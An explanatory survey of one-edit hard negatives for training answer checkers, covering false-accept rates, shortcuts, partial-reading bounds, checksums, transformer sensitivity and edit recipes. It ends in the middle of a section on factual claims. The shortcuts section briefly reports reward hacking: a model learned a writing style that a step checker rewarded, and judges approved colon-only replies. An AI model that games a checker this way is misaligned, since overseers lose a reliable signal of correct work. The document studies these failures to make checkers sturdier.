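# One-edit hard negatives for training answer checkers

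## Checkers, wrong answers and shortcuts

A one-edit hard negative is a wrong answer created by making one small change to a correct one, such as changing a digit, flipping a sign, swapping two variables or introducing an error into one step of an argument. Developers use these answers to train checkers, which are models that judge whether an answer is correct. The negatives are "hard" because they look almost exactly like correct answers. If every wrong answer in the training data looks obviously wrong, a checker can learn to spot wrong answers by their appearance without learning to work through the problem.

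Long multiplication is a convenient example because anyone can check it. The product 1234 × 5678 is 7,006,652, the sum of four partial products: 9,872 (from 1234 × 8), 86,380 (× 70), 740,400 (× 600) and 6,170,000 (× 5000). A seven-digit number picked at random, such as 3,481,907, is a random negative, meaning a wrong answer drawn without regard to the correct one. Raising one digit of the correct product by one gives a one-edit negative, also called a near miss, such as 7,016,652. Both numbers are labeled "wrong", but it takes far less work to see that the random negative is wrong.

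### Training a checker, and what people use it for

A checker takes a problem and a proposed answer and returns a score p between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained on answers labeled y = 1 if correct (positives) and y = 0 if wrong (negatives). For each example, the training program computes a loss, typically the cross-entropy −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. A wrong answer has a loss of 2.30 if the checker scores it 0.9 and 0.11 if the checker scores it 0.1. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so a model that multiplies to check the answer and a model that has only learned some habit of the people who wrote the wrong answers have the same loss if they give the same scores.

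*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of marking errors, groups programs that mark answers by what they compare an answer with. Some extract the final answer and match it against a key by fixed rules. Others run code against unit tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof assistant such as Lean. Still others are language models, either prompted or trained to judge answers. "Checker" here means the trained model, which papers also call a verifier, a critic or a reward model. If there is a key, a program can catch 7,016,652 by comparing two strings. A trained model is useful when there is no key, or when right answers come in more forms than fixed rules can cover.

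The simplest use of a checker is to choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N, a language model produces several candidates, say sixteen, and the user receives the one the checker scores highest. One badly overrated wrong answer among the sixteen is enough to make the checker select a wrong answer.

Developers also use the checker's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, the model in training produces a group of answers to one problem. Each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, and the update depends on how far each reward is from the group's average. Suppose the checker accepts two answers out of eight. The average is 0.25, so before scaling each accepted answer counts for +0.75 and each rejected one for −0.25. If one of the two accepted answers is 7,016,652, the update reinforces it as strongly as it would 7,006,652. Gupta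 and Joshi conclude more generally that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

The most ambitious use is oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems on work that people struggle to check themselves. Researchers already face this difficulty when they build tests for checkers. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find errors in solutions written by language models. The experts hesitated so much over competition problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team had to discard about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on where the first error was, or whether there was one.

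### Judging the answer and judging the steps

A checker can look at the final answer alone or at every step that leads to it. A model of the step-by-step sort is a step checker; papers call it a process reward model. The difference shows up as soon as the multiplication has its working written out. Here the number 96,380 has replaced 86,380, and the slip has gone through into the total:

| Step | Correct solution | Solution with one slip |
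|---|---|---|
| 0. 1234 × 8 | 9,872 | 9,872 |
| 1. 1234 × 70 | 86,380 | 96,380 |
| 2. 1234 × 600 | 740,400 | 740,400 |
| 3. 1234 × 5000 | 6,170,000 | 6,170,000 |
| 4. Sum | 7,006,652 | 7,016,652 |

An answer checker can only reject the total, while a step checker should point to step 1. It is less clear how a step checker should judge step 4, where the addition is correct and only its input is wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only for the earliest error. In one of their examples, a model must find an angle with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the false rule that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), and then takes a valid step from the resulting wrong angle. The label marks the false rule and doesn't cover the steps after it.

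Judging the final answer also misses errors that happen to cancel. If the solution above also had 730,400 in place of 740,400, the total would be the correct 7,006,652. Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on the grade-school GSM8K set, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024 and earlier, so the exact rates have probably changed since, but for every model the rate rose with the difficulty of the problems.

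Labels for steps cost more than labels for answers. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes where step labels come from. For the dataset PRM800K, people labelled the steps by hand. Math-Shepherd instead has a model finish the solution many times from a given step, and scores the step by how often the finished solutions reach the right answer. This measures whether a step is promising, which is not quite the same as whether it is valid. A one-edit negative also provides a step label, because whoever changed 86,380 to 96,380 knows which step is wrong.

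### Two ways to err, and one score

A false accept is a wrong answer that the checker passes as correct, such as 7,016,652. A false reject is a correct answer that it flags as wrong, as 7.006652 × 10⁶ would be if the checker rejected it. The false-accept rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the checker passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of *correct* answers that it flags.

A checker can bring either rate to zero by giving the same verdict every time, so a useful score has to count both. ProcessBench F1, the usual score for step checkers, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is accuracy on solutions with an error, where only naming the first wrong step counts as a hit. The other is accuracy on solutions with no error, where the checker must say that all steps are correct. With accuracies a and b the score is 2ab/(a + b). A checker that locates 60% of first errors and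 clears 90% of the sound solutions scores 72%. One that clears everything has accuracies of 0% and 100% and scores 0, where a plain average would have given it 50. (The name is a little unfortunate, because F1 elsewhere means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without establishing whether the answer is correct. Random negatives allow many shortcuts. A number ending in 4 times a number ending in 8 must end in 2, and nine out of ten random seven-digit numbers do not. A checker that looks only at the last digit would therefore reject 90% of random negatives and no correct answers. If it also used a rough estimate of size to check that the leading digit is 7, it would accept only about one random negative in ninety. On a test set with equal numbers of correct answers and random negatives, this checker would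 be right more than 99% of the time, but it would still accept the wrong answer 7,016,652. One-edit negatives remove most of these cues, but not all.

Real checkers also respond to cues that have less to do with correctness than last digits do. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which language-model judges approved responses that contained only a colon. They also cite Tiwari and colleagues, who trained a model with a step checker's scores as its reward and then rephrased the model's solutions. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the model had learned was a way of writing that the step checker scored highly.

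### Mined mistakes and manufactured ones

The term "hard negative" comes from computer vision. A program that detects faces in photographs must classify every patch of every image, and nearly all patches are background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) gives ratios as extreme as 100,000 background examples to one object. In the mid-1990s Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on all the faces and a small random set of backgrounds, ran it, added the patches where it raised a false alarm to the training set, and trained it again. They called this bootstrapping; most people now call it hard-negative mining. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) used the same loop two decades later with a neural network as the detector. Mining needs a trained detector and a large pool of labelled material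 to run it on, because it collects mistakes the detector has actually made. One-edit negatives have the same aim but are made by editing correct answers, so they can be produced before any checker exists. However, nobody knows in advance whether the checker would have accepted these manufactured mistakes.

### Checkers that accept too much

In their synthesis of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer matching mostly fails by rejecting correct answers, whereas language models that mark answers tend to accept wrong ones. They report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, a language-model verifier "produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives".

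Those numbers come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An appendix to the original study reports 168 false accepts and 81 false rejects among 500 answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, but a reader of the synthesis would naturally read them as error rates among the wrong answers and the correct answers, because that is how the synthesis defines its terms.

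The true rates must be higher. At least 81 of the answers were correct, which leaves at most 419 wrong ones, so the verifier accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers. The appendix does not give the number of wrong answers, but the same model scores 52.0% on MATH-500 elsewhere in the paper. If that score held here, there would be 260 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, giving an estimated false-accept rate of 70% and a false-reject rate of 31%. The verifier was mistaken on 249 of the 500 answers. Whatever the split between correct and wrong answers, the counts imply that it accepted correct answers at a rate at most 3.5 percentage points above its rate for wrong ones. The figure therefore shows a lean towards accepting, but it would be a mistake to treat it as typical, because it comes from a verifier that barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

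Cai and colleagues print one false accept. The problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model copied the sum incorrectly and then produced a long run of empty answer boxes, but the verifier accepted the response, which was far from a near miss. A rule-based program made no false accepts and 52 false rejects on the same 500 items. In the printed example, the expected answer was 448/15625, and the program rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672.

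Using verdicts of this quality as rewards harms training. Cai and colleagues trained four small models with rewards directly from a language-model judge, and all four had lower average scores across six mathematics benchmarks than when they were trained with rewards from the rule-based program. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after training on the judge's rewards, while training on the rule-based rewards raised it to 15.9%.

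Not all checkers lean toward accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite El Mansouri and colleagues, who measured a false-accept rate of only 2.0% and a false-reject rate of 39.2% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. However, they tested it on artificially corrupted wrong answers, and a checker that catches those may not catch the errors models make unprompted.

Zhou and colleagues report a more worrying result, also in the synthesis, for a verifier that works without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The most likely explanation is that stronger models make mistakes that look more like correct work. If so, a checker trained only on obvious errors will be least useful for the stronger models, which most need checking.

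## Why one edit defeats most shallow checks, and which it does not

A checker that examines only part of an answer can score very well against random negatives, but its accuracy against one-edit negatives has a provable upper limit. This limit doesn't apply to simple checks that use the whole answer, and some of those catch nearly every one-digit edit.

### A ceiling for partial reading

Suppose a correct answer has n positions (digits, symbols or tokens), and changing one of them, chosen uniformly at random, produces a negative. The checker judges the correct answer and the negative separately. It may do any amount of computation on the problem, and may even have the correct answer stored, but it reads only k of the n positions in each answer it judges.

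With probability 1 − k/n the edit falls outside those k positions. The checker then has identical input both times and gives the same verdict both times, so it is right about one answer and wrong about the other. With probability k/n the edit falls inside, and the checker can at best be right about both. On balanced pairs, therefore,

accuracy ≤ (k/n) × 1 + (1 − k/n) × 1/2 = 1/2 + k/(2n).

On the product 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the checker that looks only at the last digit scores 95% against random negatives. Against one-digit edits, it rejects only the one in seven that fall on the last digit, so it scores 1/2 + 1/14, or 57.1%. Checking the leading digit as well raises the score only to 64.3%. A checker has to read at least six of the seven digits to score above 90% on the edits. In a proof of 200 tokens, a checker that reads 20 of them scores at most 55%.

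The same reasoning explains why random negatives are easy. If a negative differs from the correct answer in m positions instead of one, the ceiling rises to 1/2 + km/(2n), capped at 1. A random number differs from the right product in about nine tenths of its digits, so m/n is 0.9 and a check that reads a single digit can reach at most 95% accuracy.

A checker gains nothing here by choosing each position based on what it has read so far. Theorists model such a procedure as a decision tree, in which each query's result determines the next query. *Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (2010), a survey of the theory, measures a tree by its depth, the largest number of queries it can make. Suppose the checker reads k positions when run on the correct answer. If the edit is at none of them, the first query returns the same digit on the negative, so the checker makes the same second query,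 and so on to the same verdict. The edit was chosen without regard to those positions, so it misses them all with probability at least 1 − k/n, as before. Choosing positions at random doesn't help either, because the bound holds for every outcome of the coin flips and therefore on average.

The derivation holds only if the edit's position is unpredictable. If the person making the negatives always changed the last digit, the last-digit checker would score 100%.

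Proving an answer right also requires checking more of it than proving it wrong. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) uses the term "certificate" for a set of positions whose values settle the result, whatever the other positions contain. One wrong digit is a certificate that a product is wrong, but the only certificate for the correct product is all seven digits, because changing any one of them would make it wrong.

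### Checks that read everything and compute little

A checker must therefore read every position to get a perfect score, but it can read them all without doing the multiplication. Casting out nines, an old method of checking arithmetic, is an example. It relies on the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9. The digits of 1234 add up to 10, which leaves 1, and those of 5678 add up to 26, which leaves 8, so the product must leave 1 × 8 = 8. The correct product, 7,006,652, passes because its digits add up to 26, which leaves 8. The near miss 7,016,652 fails because its digits add up to 27, which leaves 0.

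Replacing one digit changes the digit sum by between 1 and 9, and the remainder modulo 9 stays the same only if the change is exactly 9. Casting out nines therefore catches every one-digit substitution except changing a 0 to a 9 or a 9 to a 0. There are 63 ways to replace one digit of 7,006,652, and the check misses only the two that change a zero to a 9. On pairs built from this product, it scores 98.4% without computing any partial products.

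The digit-sum check does much worse on other errors. Swapping two digits doesn't change the digit sum, so 7,006,562 passes. A partial product written one place too far to the right also passes, because moving a number one place always changes it by a multiple of 9. Writing 8,638 instead of 86,380 gives a total of 6,928,910, which is too small by 77,742, or 9 × 8,638.

Remainders modulo 11 close these gaps. Alternately adding and subtracting the digits, starting from the right, gives the remainder. 1234 and 5678 each leave 2, so the correct product leaves 4. This check catches every one-digit substitution and every swap of unequal neighbouring digits, but it misses some other errors.

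| Answer | Error | Last digit | Modulo 9 | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,481,907 | random number | caught | caught | caught |
| 7,016,652 | 0 replaced by 1 | missed | caught | caught |
| 7,906,652 | 0 replaced by 9 | missed | missed | caught |
| 7,006,562 | neighbouring digits swapped | missed | missed | caught |
| 6,928,910 | partial product misplaced | caught | missed | caught |
| 7,005,662 | digits two places apart swapped | missed | missed | missed |

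A checker that ran all three checks would catch every one-digit edit and accept only about one random number in 990. Its test scores would be perfect or nearly perfect, but it would also accept 7,005,662 and any other answer that is off by a multiple of 990. So a perfect score on one-digit edits is not evidence that a checker multiplies. Also training on swaps and misplaced partial products would rule out the checksums that miss those errors, which is one reason to vary the kinds of edit. A larger modulus misses fewer errors but takes more work, and once the modulus is bigger than any possible error, the check is equivalent to the full multiplication.

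Researchers still have to look inside a trained network to find out what it will do, as they did with NeuroSAT, which was trained on pairs of logic formulas that differ in a single literal.

### Artifacts, and when edits remove them

Language researchers had already studied the general problem behind the last-digit shortcut. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that no single feature in a language task should give away the label. For example, the word "amazing" is not enough to show that a film review is favourable, because it may follow "not" or be sarcastic. For tasks with two possible labels y, they define a competency problem as one where p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, so only combinations of features can predict the label.

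Real datasets depart from this because people collect them. Gardner and colleagues model the departure as rejection. A person draws an example from the unbiased distribution, and if feature i occurs with the label 0, throws it back with probability rᵢ and draws again. Among the examples that remain, a feature that ought to be uninformative goes with label 1 at a rate of 1/(2 − rᵢ). With rᵢ = 0.5 that is two thirds. Feature i has an artifact if its observed rate p̂ differs from one half by more than chance allows, which they test with

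z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n),

where n is here the number of examples containing the feature. Collecting more data by the same process leaves the bias where it was and makes it easier to detect.

Multiplication has artifacts of this sort too. If the last digits of the two factors are evenly distributed, 27% of correct products end in 0, compared with 10% of random numbers. In a balanced set with random negatives, an answer ending in 0 is therefore correct 73% of the time, and a checker can exploit that without using the problem. With one-digit edits of seven-digit products, the figure drops to 53%, because six in seven edits leave the last digit unchanged. About 3,300 answers ending in 0 would be enough to detect the remaining bias at z = 3.

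Weak biases matter because models learn them. On SNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in the vocabulary and found many more artifacts than earlier methods had. They then gave a trained model single words as input. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words most strongly statistically associated with that label than for the words most weakly associated with it. They concede that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in context.

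The paper's main result on local edits concerns a dataset made by slightly changing biased examples and relabelling them. Let sᵢ be the probability that the label changes when feature i is present in the edited example, and eᵢ the probability that the edit changed the feature itself. If these quantities are independent across features, the edited examples are free of the artifact only when rᵢ = 0, eᵢ = 1 or sᵢ = 1/2. The first condition means the original data had no bias, and the second means changing every feature in every edit, which is infeasible for text. In practice, then, about half of the edits should change the label.

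The evidence comes from two sets of edits that people had made to existing datasets. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The median edit sensitivity of a word there was 0.43, and nearly all the artifacts were gone from the edited questions. For the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

This condition covers only the edited examples, but a checker also trains on the originals. Taken literally, the condition counts against one-edit negatives, because every edit turns a right answer into a wrong one and sᵢ is therefore 1. Substituting sᵢ = 1 and eᵢ close to 0 into the formula behind the result gives a rate of (1 − rᵢ)/(2 − rᵢ) among edited examples. With rᵢ = 0.5, a feature that occurs with label 1 two thirds of the time in the originals occurs with label 0 two thirds of the time in the edits, so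 an equal mixture of the two favours neither label. Pairing each original with its edit does the same for a checker, because a feature that the edit leaves unchanged appears once in a correct answer and once in a wrong one. Any remaining imbalance, such as the 53% above, comes from the edits that do change the feature. A developer who drops the originals, or keeps them in a different proportion, loses this cancellation.

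Gardner and colleagues call their independence assumptions very strong and treat the result as guidance. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) dispute the aim of balancing in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, pointing out that balancing single words leaves pairs of words unbalanced. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorize the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". If every combination of features were balanced, however, the model would have nothing left to learn. They ask whether any level of balancing between these two avoids both problems.

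When an answer has a single correct form and each negative differs from it by one edit, all n positions together determine the label, but any small group of them gives almost no information about it, whatever the checker does with that group. This follows from the k-of-n bound. The bound does not rule out checksums, which combine all the positions with little computation.

It is debatable whether a checksum counts as a spurious cue. In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein shows that a feature can be uninformative on its own even though changing it would change the label, and that the reverse also happens. He concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious takes knowledge of the subject. Casting out nines is a good example. Failing it proves that a product is wrong, so the cue is sound in one direction, but identifying the errors it misses takes knowledge of arithmetic.

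### Sensitivity, parity and majority

Language models read every token of an answer, so k is of little direct use for bounding their accuracy. The argument for the bound still works if we replace "reads" with "depends on". If a share q of the possible one-position edits to a correct answer would change a checker's verdict, its accuracy on the resulting pairs is at most 1/2 + q/2. For casting out nines on 7,006,652, q is 61/63.

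This is closely related to sensitivity, a standard measure in the theory of Boolean functions, which map a string of bits to 0 or 1. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that change its value. Its average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all strings of the same length.

Parity and majority are usually contrasted. Parity reports whether the number of ones is even, so every flip changes it and its sensitivity is n at every string. Majority reports whether there are more ones than zeros, so a single flip matters only when the two counts are nearly equal. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for both. With 101 bits, parity always has sensitivity 101, while majority has sensitivity 51 at about 16% of strings and 0 at the rest, for an average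 of roughly 8. Someone who reads 25 of the 101 bits and guesses from their majority will be right about the overall majority two times in three, whereas someone who reads 100 bits still has no information about the parity.

The function that judges answers behaves like parity near a correct answer and like a constant function elsewhere. If exactly one n-bit string is correct, the function has sensitivity n at that string, because flipping any bit changes the verdict. It has sensitivity 1 at each string one flip away, because only undoing that flip changes the verdict, and sensitivity 0 everywhere else.

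Random sampling almost never reveals whether a function is sensitive to one-bit changes. As Gardner and colleagues point out, the chance of drawing two strings that differ in one bit falls rapidly with length. Among 10,000 random strings of 40 bits, the expected number of such pairs is about 0.002. Without these pairs, the data don't show how sensitive the true function is, and a learner biased toward simple functions can fit them with one that is far less sensitive. An edited pair with different labels is direct evidence that the true function is sensitive at that point.

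### Why this matters for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, tend to learn functions whose output changes little when one token changes. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to how the architecture mixes information. Attention averages over positions, so in a long input of n tokens, one token can contribute only about 1/n of the result. Layer normalization, a later operation, rescales each vector by its own spread and can make a tiny difference decisive. This happens only when the spread is close to zero, and a slight change to the model's weights removes that condition. Hahn and Rofin prove that when average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even tiny random changes to the weights substantially change the output on long inputs, so training would have to find a very narrow range of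 weights and stay within it.

In one experiment, they generated random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had the models label all 1,024. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, meaning that flipping one bit changed the label less often, and the gap was widest with the fewest training examples. On strings they hadn't seen, the models thus tended to give the same label after a small change. This bias is a problem for a checker, because a small change to a correct answer can make it incorrect.

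A checker that gives a correct answer and its near miss the same score can do no better than scoring both 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 on each. With random negatives, the same checker could have a loss close to zero.

The theorems apply only loosely to checkers. They concern averages over uniformly random strings, most of which are answers so wrong that the right judgment has sensitivity 0 on them. Kövér and colleagues prove that almost every setting of a transformer's weights computes, on long enough inputs, a function with some strings of sensitivity 0. This rules out parity, which has no such strings, but not judging answers, which has many. Both sets of theorems also describe very long inputs. At moderate lengths, transformers easily learn to report the first bit of a string, which Kövér and colleagues' result also rules out for long enough inputs.

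Parity is a checksum, the sum of the bits modulo 2, and the result of casting out nines likewise changes with almost every one-digit edit. The bias ought to make such checks hard to learn on very long inputs. But Hahn and Rofin got transformers to fit parity on strings of 25 bits, so the bias won't keep a checker from learning a checksum on seven digits.

A model that writes out intermediate steps can compute the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step needs only the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's tests, the solutions found this way remained robust to small changes in the weights at lengths of around 300. By the same logic, a checker that writes out its working should have less trouble with near misses than one that gives a verdict in a single pass, though these experiments didn't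 test checkers.

Near misses in the data help only if training makes use of them. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) observes that if a learner can ask for the labels of one-bit neighbours, it can learn any parity over an unknown subset of the bits in polynomial time, even when some labels are randomly wrong. The learner flips each bit in turn, and the true label changes only if that bit is in the subset. Gradient descent doesn't automatically make this comparison. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies a small network trained on a sequence of examples in which each differs from the last in at most one bit. With a suitably designed loss, the network efficiently learns functions of a few bits, including parities. Gradient descent with large batches and a standard loss that scores each example separately still faces a barrier much like the one for independent random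 examples. Cross-entropy also scores examples separately, so shuffling near misses into ordinary training may lose some of their benefit.

Wrong labels can undo all of the benefit. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings in which some bits had been flipped at random but the labels had not changed. For a checker, the equivalent is a near miss still labelled "correct". The transformers learned sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits despite the noise, but they typically failed to recover random functions of a few bits. Even when they failed, they scored close to the best possible on validation data with the same noise, so the usual held-out test did not reveal the failure.

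## Choosing and making the edit

To make a near miss, a developer decides what kind of unit to change, where to change it, what to replace it with and how many changes to make. Making any of these choices carelessly gives the checker a new shortcut. The edit should make the answer wrong and change almost nothing else, which in practice means keeping the length and format fixed.

### The procedure

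The first step is to choose which unit of the correct answer to edit. The unit should be small, so that most of the answer stays the same, and the answer's correctness should depend on it. In the number 7,006,652, every digit qualifies. In a program, operators and variable names qualify but comments don't. In a logic formula, the natural unit is a single literal (a variable or its negation), as in NeuroSAT's training pairs.

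The developer then picks a position at random from all the places where such a unit occurs. This choice limits how accurate a checker can be if it reads only part of the answer, and it's easy to make the position predictable by accident. Suppose a program has one comparison and twelve uses of variables. If the developer first chooses between a wrong operator and a wrong variable, and then picks a place, half of the negatives have a wrong comparison. A checker that reads only the comparison can then reach 75% accuracy. Picking from all thirteen places with equal probability lowers that to 54%, but leaves few examples with a wrong comparison.

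The replacement should be something that could appear there in a correct answer, so a digit replaces a digit, a comparison replaces a comparison, and a city replaces a city. Some replacements are still much easier to catch than others. For example, the product of 1234 and 5678 is 7,006,652. Both factors are even, so the product must be even too, which rules out five of the nine possible replacements for the final 2. Changing the first digit to 8 gives 8,006,652, which looks wrong beside the rough estimate 1,200 × 5,700 = 6,840,000. Changing the tens digit to 6 gives 7,006,662, which is even and looks fine beside the same estimate.

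A checker that reads only part of an answer is most likely to miss the error when the negative contains just one edit. But real wrong answers can contain several mistakes, and training only on single-edit negatives doesn't prepare a checker for them. A reasonable compromise is to draw the number of edits at random, with one as the most common value.

If an edit changes the number of digits in an answer, a checker can reject the answer by counting them. For example, deleting a zero from 7,006,652 leaves 706,652. Insertions and deletions also change how a language model's tokenizer splits the number. If the tokenizer groups the digits of 7006652 in threes from the left, replacing a digit changes one group, but inserting a digit near the front regroups all the digits after it.

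### A general recipe for strings

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all repetitions of 01. Deciding whether a string belongs to the set is a checking task in which the true label is cheap to compute, so it is a good place to study negatives. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, built a benchmark of 18 such languages, called FLaRe. Their recipe for a negative is the same for every language:

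1. Choose between a random string and an edited one with equal probability.
2. For a random string, draw a length from the permitted range and fill it with random symbols.
3. For an edited string, take a positive and draw a number of edits K from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/2, so that half of these strings get one edit, a quarter get two and an eighth get three. Each edit is an insertion, a replacement or a deletion, with equal probability, at a random position.
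4. Test whether the result belongs to the language. If it does, throw it away and start again.

The last step is necessary because an edited positive is sometimes still a positive. Deleting the final two symbols of 010101 leaves 0101, which is also a repetition of 01. For the same reason, K is only an upper limit on a negative's distance from the nearest positive.

Discarding strings also changes the mix of random and edited negatives. The language First, for example, contains every binary string that starts with 1. Half of all random strings break that rule, but an edit to a string of 20 symbols rarely changes the first symbol. By a rough calculation, edited strings would make up only about one in ten of the negatives left after the test at that length, even though they were half of the proposals. A developer who wants a given share of near misses has to count them after the test.

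Butoi and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs (recurrent networks with a memory cell) and transformers, each with about 64,000 parameters. The training set for each language had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, with positives and negatives equally likely, and the test strings had up to 500 symbols. These are the accuracies of the best of 40 models of each type on six of the languages:

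| Language | What a valid string is | Transformer | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | starts with 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat 01 | 01 repeated any number of times | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | has an odd number of ones | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-(2,3) | balanced brackets of two types, at most three deep | 82% | 100% | 98% |
| Cycle Navigation | moves on a ring, then the final position | 93% | 93% | 93% |
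| Binary Addition | a correct sum in binary | 88% | 92% | 92% |

No network reached 100% on any language that required copying, reversing, sorting or binary arithmetic. The transformer's 60% on Parity fits the bias against sensitive functions that Hahn and Rofin described.

In Cycle Navigation, a valid string is a series of moves (left, right or stay) on a ring of five positions, followed by the number of the final position, as in >>=<>2. Replacing a move with a random other symbol puts a digit among the moves five times in seven, and inserting a random symbol does so five times in eight. Allowing for repeated edits and discarded strings, only about 31% of the edited negatives, or 15% of all negatives, are well-formed strings with the wrong final position. A checker that checked only the format, without following the moves, would therefore score about 93%, as the best network of each type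 did.

Butoi and colleagues' inspection of the networks' errors agrees with this estimate. The worst errors on Cycle Navigation were on strings with the right format and the wrong final digit, and larger models, more training data and more near misses didn't fix them. On Binary Addition, the RNN's and LSTM's worst errors were all on well-formed sums with incorrect arithmetic. Binary Addition strings consist of 0, 1, + and =, so replacing a digit with a random other symbol creates a stray + or = two times in three, and a checker can again reject the result by its format alone.

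This is the best evidence for keeping the format fixed. If edits replaced moves only with moves and digits only with digits, every edited negative would pass a format check, and a network would need to use something closer to the calculation to score well. These networks might still not learn the calculation, since extra near misses didn't help them on Cycle Navigation.

Near misses were also harder to judge than other negatives. Butoi and colleagues plotted the loss of the best transformers for Repeat 01 and Dyck-(2,3) against the true edit distance from each negative to the nearest valid string. The loss was highest at one or two edits, even though the edited training strings were heavily weighted toward few edits.

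When the rule is available as an automaton (a diagram of states and permitted symbols), you can make negatives without a membership test. Belcak, Hofer and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Neural Model for Regular Grammar Induction*, follow a permitted path for some steps and then add a symbol that the automaton doesn't allow at that point. Some negatives end there, and others continue with a stretch that would be valid elsewhere. This method guarantees that the string is wrong and shows where it first goes wrong. Their network, designed specifically for such grammars, recovered the exact grammar in 85% of runs. They mixed these negatives with random strings and incomplete ones, and didn't measure what each type contributed.

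### Edits to programs

Programs have many places for small mistakes. The function below computes the share of values above a limit, and `ratio(a, b)` returns a divided by b.

```
def share_over(values, limit):
    over = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            over += 1
    return ratio(over, len(values))
```

Three common edits each change one line:

| Edit | Changed line | Result for [3, 5, 8, 9] with limit 5 |
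|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.5 |
| wrong operator | `if v >= limit:` | 0.75 |
| wrong variable | `if over > limit:` | 0 |
| swapped arguments | `return ratio(len(values), over)` | 2 |

All three edited programs run on this input. An edit that produced `values > limit` would compare a list with a number and crash, and a checker could learn to spot such type errors without following the program's logic. Swapping the arguments leaves the same tokens in the program, so a checker can't detect that edit by counting tokens. The wrong operator is the subtlest of the three edits because it changes the result only when some value equals the limit.

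Software testers have made edits like these since the 1970s to check their test suites. In mutation testing, a tool applies fixed rules to a program to produce many slightly altered versions, called mutants, and the tester runs the program's test suite on each. If the tests still pass on a mutant, they may miss real defects too. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains that the practice rests on two hypotheses. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers mostly write correct or nearly correct code, so small edits resemble real faults. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones.

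*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) cites several extensive studies that support the coupling effect but calls the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis inconclusive. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) treats mutants as simpler than real faults and argues that they are worth catching only if they are coupled to real ones. The coupling effect may be good enough for test suites, because tests compare outputs, and a test that exposes a wrong operator will often expose a larger fault affecting the same output.

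That argument does not apply to a trained checker, which reads the program's text. Learning to detect `>=` in place of `>` does not obviously help it detect a failure to handle an empty list, a fault the function above has if `ratio` simply divides. One-edit negatives for code therefore depend on the competent programmer hypothesis, the weaker of the two, unless training on simple faults also helps with complex ones.

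### Edits to factual claims

In a claim written in ordinary language, a single edit changes one piece of meaning, and changing one word may require changing others to keep the sentence grammatical. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) edit claims to train models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. They use GPT-4o to convert a claim into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of its concepts and the relations between them, then to edit the graph and turn it back into a sentence.

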